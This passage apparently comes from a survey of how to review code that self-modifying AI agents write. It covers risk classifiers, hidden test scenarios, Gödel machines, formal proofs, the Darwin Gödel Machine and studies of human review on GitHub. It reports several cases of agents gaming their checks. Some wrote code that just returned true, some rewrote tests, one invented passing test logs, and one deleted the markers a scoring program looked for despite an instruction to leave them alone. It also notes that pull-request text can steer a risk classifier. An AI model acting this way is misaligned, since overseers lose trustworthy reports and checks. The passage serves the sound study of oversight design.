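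Whoever writes a change can also influence the classifier without editing it. Mawer quotes Anthropic's warning that the text of a pull request can steer a classifier's answer and so reduce the number of reviewers the change needs. An agent could do this without intending to deceive. If it keeps notes on which descriptions get its changes merged quickly, it may learn to write similar ones.

Mawer argues that classifiers should be able to add reviewers but never remove those required by fixed rules, which are based on plain facts such as which files changed. Wrongly adding the security team means some extra review, whereas wrongly labeling a change "routine" can let a bad change through unread. The drawback is that the classifier no longer saves any time. Correcting a typo in a comment in the billing code still requires every reviewer specified by the rules, and time is saved only on files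 that people exempted in advance. The Claude Code team lets its classifier choose zero approvers outside the protected parts, which saves more time but puts more trust in the classifier.

Benjamin Stark writes that the software company Ona requires explicit approval from its head of product design and engineering for any change to its agent's approval criteria, evaluation logic or review prompt. The agent can approve low-risk changes, but a person always merges the code. Meta also protects its testing machinery from changes by agents without human oversight. Its RADAR system refuses runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test".

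A list of protected files can't cover everything that affects the classifier. When a company moves to a new model, the classifier's behaviour may change even if its prompt stays the same, and if the same model also writes and reviews the code, all three change together. The Claude Code team partly addresses this problem for its AI reviewer by turning past incidents into test cases and requiring any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model to improve the reviewer's score on them. The same rule could apply to the classifier, but the tests cover only incidents that somebody noticed, so a good score is weak evidence of how well it would handle new kinds of fault.

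Small risks also add up. If each low-tier change has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an incident, 10,000 such changes will cause one incident on average, even if the classifier rated every change correctly. Meta's daily limits on each runbook help by stopping one source from merging a very large number of changes before anyone notices a problem.

Having people check randomly chosen changes would test the classifier more directly, since neither the classifier nor the author could influence which changes were picked. If reviewers read 300 random low-tier changes and found none that belonged in a higher tier, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all low-tier changes were misclassified. At ten minutes per change, this would take 50 hours.

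Even a perfectly accurate risk classifier can rate only the changes submitted to it. An agent that saves a note to its memory or installs a tool mid-session doesn't open a pull request, so the change gets no risk tier and no approver unless the scaffold's developers made such changes wait for approval.

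## The case for checking behaviour instead of reading code

An agent that saves a note to its memory bypasses code review, but people can still test how it behaves afterwards. The third position is that people should judge every system this way, by what it does, and stop reading most machine-written code.

Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, makes a moderate version of this case in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*. Laycock agrees that review spreads knowledge as well as catching bugs, but asks why teams wait until the code is finished to do this work. Colleagues could compare solutions before anyone builds one, teach juniors by programming in pairs, and turn structural decisions into automatic checks. People would then read code only by exception, such as when a change crosses a security boundary or the team feels unsure about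 it. In practice this is close to scaling approval to risk, except that by default nobody reads a change.

Others have gone further. The podcaster Bronsdon (2026) writes in *My Robot Army*, "I don't read code anymore." Bronsdon has models from different companies check each other's work and makes an exception only for truly critical software. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) concedes that it isn't safe to stop reading code, but has stopped anyway to keep up with how fast machines write it. For a service that reports live football scores, Martin would start from what users need: the scores match the game, no passwords leak into the logs, and answers arrive within 200 milliseconds. An agent writes tests for these requirements, and Martin tries out the finished program without reading the code or going through the tests line by line.

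At least two companies have teams that work this way. One is StrongDM, which sells access-control software. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by its co-founder McCarthy (2026), lists the team's rules, including "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The other is OpenAI, where *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines that a few engineers built in five months without writing any code themselves. People may review its pull requests but don't have to. Lopopolo later said in Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that most human review now happens after the code is merged.

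### What a test can do that a reader can't

The argument starts with the volume of code to review. Counting changes understates that volume because the changes are also getting bigger. Laycock cites a figure from Meta, where the average number of lines of code in a change submitted by a person reportedly grew by 106% in a year.

Reading also misses faults. Martin points out that no number of human review rounds ever guaranteed a release without bugs. Tests can't guarantee that either, so the argument depends on what each hour of work achieves. A reviewer reads a change once, whereas a test runs on that change and every later one. In an example similar to the search timeout, when a missing time limit causes an alert, Lopopolo asks OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to add the limit and to write a rule into the project's documentation that every network call must have one. Agents that write or review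 later changes then work from that rule.

For self-modification, there is a stronger argument than the one about volume. People can compare an agent's behaviour before and after a change to any layer, including memory and weights, where reading helps little. Tallam used this comparison to catch the agent that stayed decisive after its old instructions were restored.

### Tests outside the agent's reach

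StrongDM's team found that ordinary tests weren't enough, because its agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing code that just returned `true` to pass a narrow test. McCarthy adds that an agent can rewrite a test stored in the codebase to match faulty code.

The team therefore switched to scenarios, which are descriptions of a user completing a whole task, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges what fraction of the runs would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working imitations of Slack, Google Drive and other services that its product connects to. The team can also use these imitations to test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

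In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) likens the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective. Willison's main reservation is cost, since McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, or about $20,000 a month. The satisfaction score also doesn't distinguish minor failures from serious ones. If 99% of runs satisfy the user, the other 1% might involve slow pages or former employees who can still log in.

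Faults that the tests miss can be found only once the software is in use. Lopopolo's project has few checks that can block a merge, on the reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That was reasonable for a product used mostly by OpenAI's own staff, but it is harder to defend for software that guards other companies' systems. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's rules invert the usual way of assigning responsibility for software. McCarthy's and Lopopolo's accounts show that teams can build working products this way, but neither gives a fault rate, so they don't show how reliable the products are.

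Tests, including hidden ones, try only some inputs and cover only what somebody thought to check. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test. A mathematical proof can at least cover every input, and one famous design for a self-modifying program relies on proof alone.

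### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its designers give it axioms, or starting assumptions, about its hardware, initial code and environment, and a utility function that measures how well it is doing, for example by its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

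One part of the program works on its tasks while another searches for a rewrite together with a proof about it. The program makes the switch once it has proved that, at a stated moment,

`u(switch to the new code) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)`

The right-hand side includes everything the program might find later if it waited. Suppose a rewrite brings a quick gain but deletes the search routine, which would have found something much better next week. Keeping the current code is then worth more, so the program can't prove the inequality and doesn't switch. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, every switch the program makes is globally optimal relative to the chosen utility function.

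The proof also has to account for how a change will affect all later changes, which addresses the worry that one fault will lead to others. A person reading a ten-line diff can't work out all those effects. The program may rewrite any part of itself, even its utility function if the replacement scores higher under the old one.

Some changes are easy to justify in this way. The program can approve a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof search without calculating either utility exactly. It only has to show that the time saved over its lifetime is more than the short time the edit takes.

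It is much harder to prove that raising a search timeout from ten seconds to thirty would help. A proof would need axioms about how often slow sites answer within thirty seconds, how much users mind waiting, and what the language model does with the extra pages. Schmidhuber allows axioms about probabilities, so the program could prove that the change helps on average, but somebody would still have to supply realistic axioms. The language model is the biggest obstacle, because nobody can write axioms that predict how it will respond to a new situation.

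Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about tools in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A test-running tool designed for one setup may confuse a coding agent in another, even though adding such a tool sounds like an obvious improvement. They say it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, and their system tests changes on coding benchmarks instead.

Requiring proof also limits the machine in principle. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass up changes it can't prove are improvements. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, and argues that people can't do much without a proof either. Everyday engineering suggests otherwise, since people raise timeouts without proving anything, watch what happens and revert the change if it goes badly.

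### Machine-checked proof in 2026

Engineers can often prove that a program has one stated property, such as never writing outside its own memory, even though proving that a change is beneficial is rarely practical. Proving such a property is called formal verification. A specification states the property in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

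Until recently, proving code correct took too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work on seL4, an operating-system kernel verified in 2009, at about 20 person-years. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, noted that AI agents had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks but that AI could not yet prove it correct.

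Progress since then has been fast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), explains that they rule out memory errors for inputs of up to 64 megabytes.

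*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, down to the processor's instructions. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). Some verified software is already in commercial use, such as SampCert, which generates the random noise in an Amazon privacy service (Lean talk, 2026).

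In these projects, people have a principled reason not to read most of what the agents write. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes agents that verified a small operating-system kernel with 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Most of those lines are proofs, and their content hardly matters as long as Rocq accepts them and the final theorem is the right one.

Agents are less reliable when they have to write both a program and its proof. The best agent fully solved 27 of the 43 multi-part software projects in the benchmark *Vero* (August 2026), but it proved none of the specifications for the hardest projects.

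### An ordered list with nothing in it

Suppose somebody asks an agent for a sorting function and specifies that the returned list must always be in ascending order. The agent writes this:

`def sort(items): return []`

If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. An empty list contains no two items in the wrong order, so a proof assistant will accept the proof. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, because the function could return a list of zeros. The specification also has to say that every value appears in the output exactly as often as in the input. Even then, the function might be too slow to use, because the specification doesn't limit its running time.

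The same gap can appear in real projects. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. This property is essential, but a program that never compressed anything would have it too.

A proof also assumes that the software underneath works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with unusual inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which Lean programs run.

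For a Gödel machine, the utility function is the specification. Schmidhuber mentions an environment that rewards a machine for repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In that environment, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, and this counts as an improvement under its utility function.

### Who reads the specification

Somebody therefore still has to review the specification and the tests. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue that this review has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had Claude translate Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into Lean, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that when a model also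 decides what to prove, the result doesn't show whether the code is correct.

Supporters reply that a specification is shorter than the code and changes less often. The complete rule for sorting takes two sentences, and engineers can rewrite the sorting function ten times without changing the rule. The saving is smaller for complicated software. The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Reading those 26,000 lines would take 130 hours at 200 lines an hour, though some of them describe the processor, so other projects could reuse them.

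A short specification can still be wrong, as the one-line rule for sorting was. *Vero* lets agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which helped its developers find errors. That check misses specifications that are too weak, such as the sorting rule, which allowed an empty list. To find those, a reviewer could ask an agent for the most useless program that still meets the specification. For the sorting rule, a program that always returns an empty list would immediately reveal the error.

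The reply works less well for tests, which can easily be longer than the code they check. Martin doesn't read them line by line, so if a test misses its requirement, the main human safeguard is that Martin also tries the program.

The specification and the hidden tests need the same protection as the approval rules, because an agent that can edit them can make almost any change pass. If supporters of this position require a person to approve every edit to them, they are applying the strictest of the three rules to those few files.

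### Where the positions part

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Judging a system by its behaviour works only if automatic tests can tell a good change from a bad one, even when the system has learned what the tests reward. Requiring a person to approve every change makes most sense if human reviewers find faults in machine-written code. If an AI reviewer finds those faults just as well, there is less reason to have people review the risky changes, except to keep people responsible and in control of the rules.

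The other two questions concern what happens when people do need to read the code. One is whether they can understand programs produced by an automated search. The other is whether a codebase that agents write and nobody reads stays easy and safe to change. Lopopolo, whose team had worked with such a codebase for five months, says the team doesn't yet know how well its structure will hold up over years.

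## Whether automatic tests can tell a good change from a bad one

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own Python code, is a direct test of this question because no person approves its changes. Test scores determine which versions of itself it builds on.

Most of those scores come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change. Two sets of hidden tests then check that change. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is gone. The second passes before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the agent broke something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

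### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The machine keeps an archive of its own versions. The first is a simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Zhang and colleagues then ran 80 rounds of the following steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few children.
2. Have a separate language model read the log of a task the parent failed and describe one general improvement.
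3. Have the parent make that improvement in a copy of its own code. The result is the child.
4. Score the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on another 140 if it is among the best so far.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing a version in the first step is proportional to

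`1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)`

where `score` is the share of tasks solved and `children` counts only children that can still edit code. A version that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless version that solves only a fifth of its tasks (0.047). The search therefore keeps returning to mediocre versions that nobody has explored yet.

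Tests are very good at catching changes that break the system completely. In the main run, only 51% of the children could still edit code at a basic level, and the first ten tasks were enough to filter out the rest.

### What eighty rounds achieved

The best version solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the machine with parts of the design removed:

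| How the system chose and made changes | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the highest-scoring version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the newest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit handicapped every later one. Always building on the highest scorer also did worse than the full system. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors include two versions, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted a change only if the score went up would have rejected both, ending the line before it reached that agent. The tests worked well for picking a winner from a large archive but would have been a poor yes-or-no check on each change.

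The comparison isn't quite even, because the full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. Each SWE-bench figure also seems to come from one run. On Polyglot, where the tests are much cheaper, three runs of the full machine averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the overall gain is probably not due to luck.

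The improvements were ordinary engineering. The machine added to its own code a way to view selected lines of a file and a way to replace an exact piece of text. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

One of the changes behind the best agent discards an answer and tries again if the answer is empty or changes only test files. This is sensible, but the published code recognises a test file only if the full path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. An answer that changed only `package/tests/test_dates.py` would therefore count as a real fix. The agent's own tests for this check pass because they all use paths beginning with `tests/`. A programmer who reads the function and knows that many projects keep tests in nested folders would probably notice the mistake. The benchmark score does not reveal it, because the check still helps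 on some tasks and does no harm on the others.

Some of the gains also depended on the language model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked even better with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of tasks against 19.0% for the original agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini did only slightly better than the original agent with either Claude model (33.3% against 32.0%, and 36.8% against 35.6%). Zhang and colleagues count these small gains as evidence that the improvements are general, which seems generous. A company that switches models would have to retest its agent's old changes.

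### A perfect score for the wrong reason

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one case it produced a log of passing tests that had never run. Sakana AI explains that the invented log then became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its own changes as tested.

Zhang and colleagues asked the system to modify itself so that it stopped inventing tool use. They wrote a score, with a maximum of 2.0, that rewarded versions whose logs showed real tool use and no invented tool use. One version reached 1.67 with genuine fixes, such as deleting invented output from the text. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes by removing the markers that the scoring program looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The agent still invented tool use, but the program no longer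 detected it.

The false fix scored best of all the versions in the archive. People noticed it because the archive records every change and its ancestry, and somebody read the changes. Reading them was practical in an experiment with 150 rounds whose designers were already suspicious of high scores.

The scoring code was hidden from the agent during the run. Zhang and colleagues found that such false fixes were more common when the agent could see the scoring code, which supports StrongDM's decision to keep its test scenarios outside the codebase. But hiding the scoring code didn't prevent the problem here, because the markers were in the agent's own code. For a score to be trustworthy, the records it is based on also have to be out of the agent's reach.

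### A version's score and its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine's progress also depends on the assumption that an agent with a high coding score is good at improving itself, as *Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up to the project, points out. The assumption is plausible for an agent whose self-improvement is itself a coding task.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked whether a version's score predicts how well its descendants do. After a run had finished, they compared each version's score with the best score any of its descendants reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. A correlation of 0.29 means that a version's own score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

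They propose judging a version by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Ideally, the value of version `a` would be

`CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′), over every a′ in the clade of a ]`

where `U` is the share of tasks a version solves and `E` is the average over all the ways the rest of the search could go. In words, it is the score to expect from the best member of the family when the search ends. CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Under some simplifying assumptions, a search that knew the true values could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine, which had to prove that each rewrite was worthwhile. Nobody knows them in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses an estimate:

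`tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade`

Suppose version A passes 6 of 10 tests, and its two children pass 3 and 2. A's clade has then passed 11 of 30, or 37%. Version B passes 4 of 10, but its children pass 6 and 7, so its clade has passed 17 of 30, or 57%. A search guided by each version's own score would modify A next, while one guided by clade scores would usually modify B. The machine adds some randomness to the choice, which gives versions with few test results a better chance of being chosen.

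This estimate correlated much more strongly with the later success of descendants, at 0.78 and 0.63. To keep the comparison fair, Wang, Piękos and colleagues calculated the estimate without the branch containing the best descendant.

The effect on the final agents was smaller. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The new machine had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231, although some of that reduction came from running more work in parallel. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also beat the original by 5.3 points on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used.

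A new version has no descendants, so its clade score is just its own score and adds nothing to the decision whether to merge it. After a few more rounds, the clade score can show that an earlier change was a dead end, which is useful if the team has kept the older versions, but it can't replace a judgment made before the change takes effect.

Test scores may also be a better guide for some kinds of work than for others. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules based on these scores could pick, from groups of four evolved agents, the one whose children would improve on it most. The rules picked the right agent 56% to 60% of the time on coding tasks, but only 9% to 18% of the time on banking tasks. A random choice would be right 25% of the time. High scorers have less room to improve, which puts them at a disadvantage on this measure, so the results don't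 directly contradict the correlations from the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

### A fix that breaks something else

Suppose an agent raises its search timeout from ten seconds to thirty, and a task that depended on a slow site now succeeds. Another task has a two-minute limit and involves six sites, five of which are down. Waiting for those five used to take 50 seconds. It now takes 150, so the task fails. The new line of code has no bug, but it applies to every task, and only some tasks needed the longer timeout.

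Standing instructions can also help one task and harm another. A rule to double-check every file path before deleting anything may help one task succeed but make another run out of steps. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often this damage occurs. The agents in their September study wrote rules for themselves in plain language after a failure, and a separate program that the agents couldn't edit decided which rules to keep.

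Where possible, that program replayed earlier sessions with the new rule added. It chose up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two "protected" sessions in which something had gone well, and scored each from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as whether the agent called the right tools. A rule passed if it raised the relevant measure by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and lowered no measure by 0.05 or more in any session. Where replay was impossible, the program checked whether the failure recurred in the next three sessions. That check can't detect harm to other tasks, and on the one benchmark where it was the only check used, it rejected nothing in four runs.

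Across 16 runs, with four models on four sets of tasks, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the program rejected 1,062. It based 383 of those rejections on replay: 172 of the rules hadn't fixed the problem that prompted them, and 211 had fixed it but also damaged something that used to work. The program also accepted 420 rules based on replay, so 631 rules fixed their own problem. A developer who reran only the failing task would have accepted all 631, including the third that did measurable harm elsewhere.

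The true share could be higher, because two protected sessions can't represent everything an agent does, or lower, because agents vary from one run to the next. Five sessions with four measures each give 20 chances for a score to drop. If each score had a 3% chance of dropping by 0.05 through luck alone, the program would reject 46% of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues didn't repeat replays to see how often the verdict changed, so nobody knows how many of the 211 were false alarms.

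Each of the 16 runs had a matching run of the same agent without the harness. The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, by 0.004 to 0.146. Only two of the differences were statistically significant on their own, but it would be unlikely for all 16 to go in the same direction by chance.

It is less clear which part of the process produced the result. The matched comparison agents wrote no lasting rules, so the result supports the combination of noticing failures, writing rules and testing them. Isolating the test's effect would require running the same agents but accepting every rule immediately, which Tayebati and colleagues name as the main missing comparison. The harness also raised total costs by 72% and made runs take 1.7 to 7 times as long.

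Rules that pass one at a time can still do harm together. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a set of long tasks in simulated apps, the agent with the harness led by 0.017 in the first quarter of the run and trailed by 0.016 in the last. Over the same period, its active rules grew from an average of 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too many for the model to use well. A second check replayed old sessions with all the rules in force, but it tested for drops of 0.05 in single sessions and could easily miss a smaller decline spread over many tasks. Three of the other four runs with such detailed records improved as rules accumulated.

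These rules were text, but changes to code have similar side effects. The agents in *Beneath the Surface* could edit their prompts and tools, and half of them could also rewrite their scaffold's source code. All 16 final versions solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved, and failed some that it had. In one case, the average success rate on banking tasks rose by 5.2 points, while the agent solved 13 new tasks and failed 10 that the original had solved.

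Part of that turnover is probably luck. A task counted as solved if the agent managed it at least once in eight attempts. If an unchanged agent has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, there is about a one-in-four chance that it will solve the task in one batch of eight and fail it in the next. But the logs also point to some real differences in behaviour. In the failures, agents passed wrong arguments to tools, stopped too early, or produced solutions that worked locally but not in the environment the task required.

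Rejecting every change that makes any task worse would also discard many good changes. *Beneath the Surface* tested a milder form of this rule on past runs, accepting a change only if average success rose and regressions stayed below a small limit. This rule kept the best available version in six of 16 cases, while the original rules had kept it in 15. The comparison favors the original rules, because they kept more versions overall and so were more likely to include the best one. Instead of banning all regressions, it may work better to name the tasks that must never get worse, such as issuing refunds correctly, and judge the rest by their average.

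### What a passing score leaves out

Small losses are hard to detect even on tasks that the tests cover. An agent that solves half of all such tasks will typically score about six points too high or too low on a sample of 60. A team would need about 2,000 task runs per version to be reasonably sure of a three-point difference between two versions, or somewhat fewer if both attempt the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues paid about $350 to run 60 SWE-bench tasks, and at that price 2,000 runs per version would cost more than $20,000 to check one change. An agent that makes many changes could lose a point at a time without any single test detecting it.

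Automatic tests also miss effects that their tasks don't cover. The first 60 SWE-bench tasks for the Darwin Gödel Machine came from two projects, Django and Sphinx, so a change that made the agent worse at other kinds of software could easily pass. The score also doesn't measure cost. In *Beneath the Surface*, 11 of the 16 evolved agents became more reliable, but eight of those 11 cost more per attempt than the original.

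Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests submitted with a particular fix may be too strict for a benchmark, because programmers write them to check that fix and not every valid solution. For instance, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that wasn't in the bug report. An agent that evolves against such tests may get better at guessing one programmer's habits. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, after finding many problems with it.

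Asking maintainers to review code that passes the tests is a more direct way to find out what the tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

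Maintainers are also an imperfect standard. They reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged and accepted only 68%, so METR reports its results relative to that figure.

The maintainers had to choose among three reasons for refusing a change: it failed at its main job, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. SWE-bench's two sets of tests are meant to catch the first two problems, so even for those, a pass is weaker evidence than it looks.

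The tests don't measure code quality, so a tangled function that returns the right answer passes as easily as a clear one. The benchmark doesn't cover a self-modifying agent's own source code at all, because it only runs the agent's answers to other people's bug reports. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make that source code too complex for people to understand. An agent's scaffold could double in length and fill up with abandoned features while its score stayed the same, and nothing in the Darwin Gödel Machine's scoring would favour a tidier version.

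## What human reviewers do with machine-written code

The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, so when a researcher asks people to look, they can notice problems that tests miss. In ordinary work nobody asks them to, and a person may approve a change without reading it.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) searched for traces of review on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. They took 33,596 pull requests by coding agents from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by agents and people, and sorted them by who had left a review. All 33,596 came from projects that at least 100 users had starred.

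| Who left a review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those with a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% | |
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| People and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |

People visibly took part in 16% of these pull requests and left no trace on the other 84%. (The paper's text puts the mixed group at 40.34% of reviewed pull requests, but its own counts give 31.1%. The printed figure looks like the count, 4,034, with a decimal point in the middle.)

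A maintainer can study a diff and merge it without writing a comment, so an empty record doesn't prove that nobody read the code. Duma and colleagues couldn't tell such merges from those made without reading the code. GitHub records who merged each change, but for most of these changes it doesn't show what that person checked, if anything.

### Agents' code and people's code in the same projects

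The low overall rate of human participation in agents' pull requests seems to depend more on which projects agents work in than on how reviewers react to them. Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests within the projects that had both. People visibly took part in 30.1% of the 9,616 pull requests by agents and 30.8% of the 5,574 by people. In the remaining projects, the figure for agents works out at about 10%.

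But people's comments on agents' pull requests were different. On people's pull requests, 94% of human comments were direct review, a broad category that ranges from criticism of the design to "thanks". On agents' pull requests, 66% were direct review and another 26% were instructions to an agent. Where people took part, they left an average of about 1.4 direct review comments on an agent's pull request and 2.4 on a person's.

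That difference may overstate how much less scrutiny the agents' code got. If a reviewer writes "@copilot fix the empty-list case", the sorting program classifies the comment as an instruction, even though the reviewer had to find a fault to write it. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Some of the "human" code probably also came from AI, since a developer can generate code with a chatbot and submit it under their own name. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from the human group because bots or agents appeared to have made them, but no one can filter out AI help that leaves no trace. Most comparisons of this kind are therefore between pull requests opened by agents and pull requests opened by people.

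### Merged within a minute

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied almost the same sample, 33,707 agent pull requests from AIDev, and found that 28.3% were merged less than a minute after they were opened. The median pull request in this group changed 68 lines, which is a lot to read and check in a minute.

About 98% of these instant merges came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex. Projects merged 42.9% of its pull requests instantly, compared with 2.9% of Claude's, 1.0% of Devin's and 0.1% of GitHub Copilot's. Such a large gap probably reflects how people used the tools more than how good the code was. For instance, a developer who has already read an agent's code elsewhere may open a pull request only as a formality.

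Dao and colleagues go too far in treating the instant merges as evidence that agents excel at small, well-defined tasks, because a quick merge shows only that nobody objected within a minute. If none of the instant merges drew a comment, they would account for nearly half of the unreviewed pull requests that Duma and colleagues counted.

Studies of the same dataset can reach different results depending on whether they include instant merges. Projects accepted 68.7% of the pull requests that they didn't merge instantly, and about 78% of all pull requests. The median size also depends on whether instant merges are included, and was 104 changed lines without them. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in the sample, so any average over all agents mostly describes Codex and the people who used it.

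Measures of effort differ even more. Dao and colleagues add up all reviews and comments on a pull request, including messages from bots. Duma and colleagues count people's and agents' comments separately. Other researchers count comments per conversation, meaning the thread attached to one block of code. A pull request with ten threads of one comment each would appear to take a lot of effort by the first measure and very little by the last. None of these measures includes how long a person spent reading.

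### Longer conversations, fewer questions

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. A person started the review of human-written code in 116,874 of these conversations and the review of an agent's code in 6,519. The conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer, measured in comments.

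The increase is small in absolute terms. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so those about agents' code averaged about 1.97, or roughly one extra comment for every five conversations. The extra comments may come from the agents rather than from people, because the count includes agents' replies. Agents answered in about two thirds of the conversations that a person started about an agent's code, whereas a human author who agrees with a comment may fix the code without replying.

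Some of the added discussion was wasted. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, but then said it couldn't create pull requests.

Another of the study's results probably makes agents look worse than they are. Discussions between human reviewers and human authors led to a related code change in 47.6% of cases, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. But the figure for agents counts only changes from conversations that ended before the agent replied, while the human figure covers whole discussions. About half of those shorter agent conversations led to a change.

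The differences in content may matter more. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to sort the first comment in each conversation by purpose, and its labels closely matched a person's on a sample. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their first comments were questions meant to understand it, compared with 17% when they reviewed agents' code. They were also more likely to propose a change to agents' code without asking a question or naming a weakness (32.6% against 11.7%).

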